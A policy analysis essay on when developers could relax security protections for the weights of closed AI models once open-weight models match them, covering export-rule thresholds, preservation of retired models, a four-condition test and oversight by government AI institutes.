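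A small change in wording can change which models a policy covers. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, wrote an example policy for an imaginary developer. The policy requires certain protections only for models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Read literally, this covers any closed model that is as good as even one weak, outdated open-weight model, which is nearly all of them. METR presumably meant to follow the code, which requires protection for a closed model only if no open-weight model is better.

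The American Diffusion Rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), the rule exempted closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". The controls on each closed model would therefore have ended once open-weight models overtook it, without a new government decision.

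The rule also covered developers that build on an open-weight model. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the government would control the result only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was larger. If that model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 10^26. The threshold would have risen automatically as open-weight models grew. But operations are a poor measure of danger, because better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given ability.

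In May 2025 the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI diffusion rule and would formally rescind it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that a follow-up rule reached the White House for review in February 2026. The bureau had said it planned to rescind "portions" of the original.

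### Keeping the weights of retired models

Some developers now intend to keep old weights indefinitely. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models have interests of their own. Without the exemption, the European code would require Anthropic to protect every old model for just as long.

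A developer's archive of models keeps growing, but the number of models in it that a thief could use for a new attack stays about the same. A developer that finishes three models a year will have 60 after 20 years, and only about two of them will still be ahead of free models. If each were the size of Kimi K3, all 60 would take up about 94 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large drives.

Retired models can be cheaper to protect than current ones, and more secure. Since nobody is using them, the developer can encrypt the files, disconnect the drives and divide the key between several people, without needing fast connections or software for customers. These measures also protect any private data in the weights, which the European exemption doesn't cover because it is based only on a comparison of capabilities. The risk returns if the developer puts an old model back online for researchers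 or former users, so the developer should decide then how much protection the model needs.

### When to relax, and who should decide

A reasonable test for relaxing protection would have four conditions:

- One downloadable model does at least as well on private tests of each dangerous ability, including long tasks, with both models' safeguards switched off.
- The best estimates show this, so that a weaker free model doesn't pass only because the margin of error is wide.
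- The developer and its customers no longer run closely related models that a thief could attack by studying the weights.
- The weights contain no private or classified information that still needs protection.

The first condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because an attacker could use one free model to find flaws and another to exploit them. But requiring a single model to do both is easier to test and leaves some margin for error. Nobody has a good public measure of how far free models lag on biological weapons, so a closed model with serious ability in that area couldn't pass yet.

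Waiting a little longer often costs little. Suppose three more months of protection cost $3 million, there is a 20% chance that the free model isn't really equal to the protected one, and relaxing now adds a 5% chance of theft during those months. If the free model isn't equal, a theft would cause $1 billion of damage. The expected harm from relaxing is 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $10 million, so the developer should wait. If the damage would be only $100 million, the expected harm is $1 million and the developer should relax.

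Relaxing protection for an old model may save almost nothing if it sits in the same secure data centre as newer ones, because the developer still needs the guards, locks and monitoring. Relaxing is most useful when it allows something new, such as running the model on a cheaper cloud service, giving a customer its own copy, or letting outside researchers examine the weights.

The developer shouldn't be the only judge of when to relax protection, because it gets the savings while other people bear most of the harm from a mistake. Government institutes are better placed to compare its older models with open-weight ones. CAISI and UK AISI already test closed and open-weight models on the same tasks. They could publish the scores of the best open-weight models, and a developer could ask them to confirm that its older model no longer beats those scores on any dangerous task.

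An institute could also give different answers for different protections. For example, a developer might move a matched model to an ordinary cloud service but keep its logs and encryption because of the private data. If the institute has no suitable test for a dangerous ability, the developer should keep the existing protection until such a test is available.
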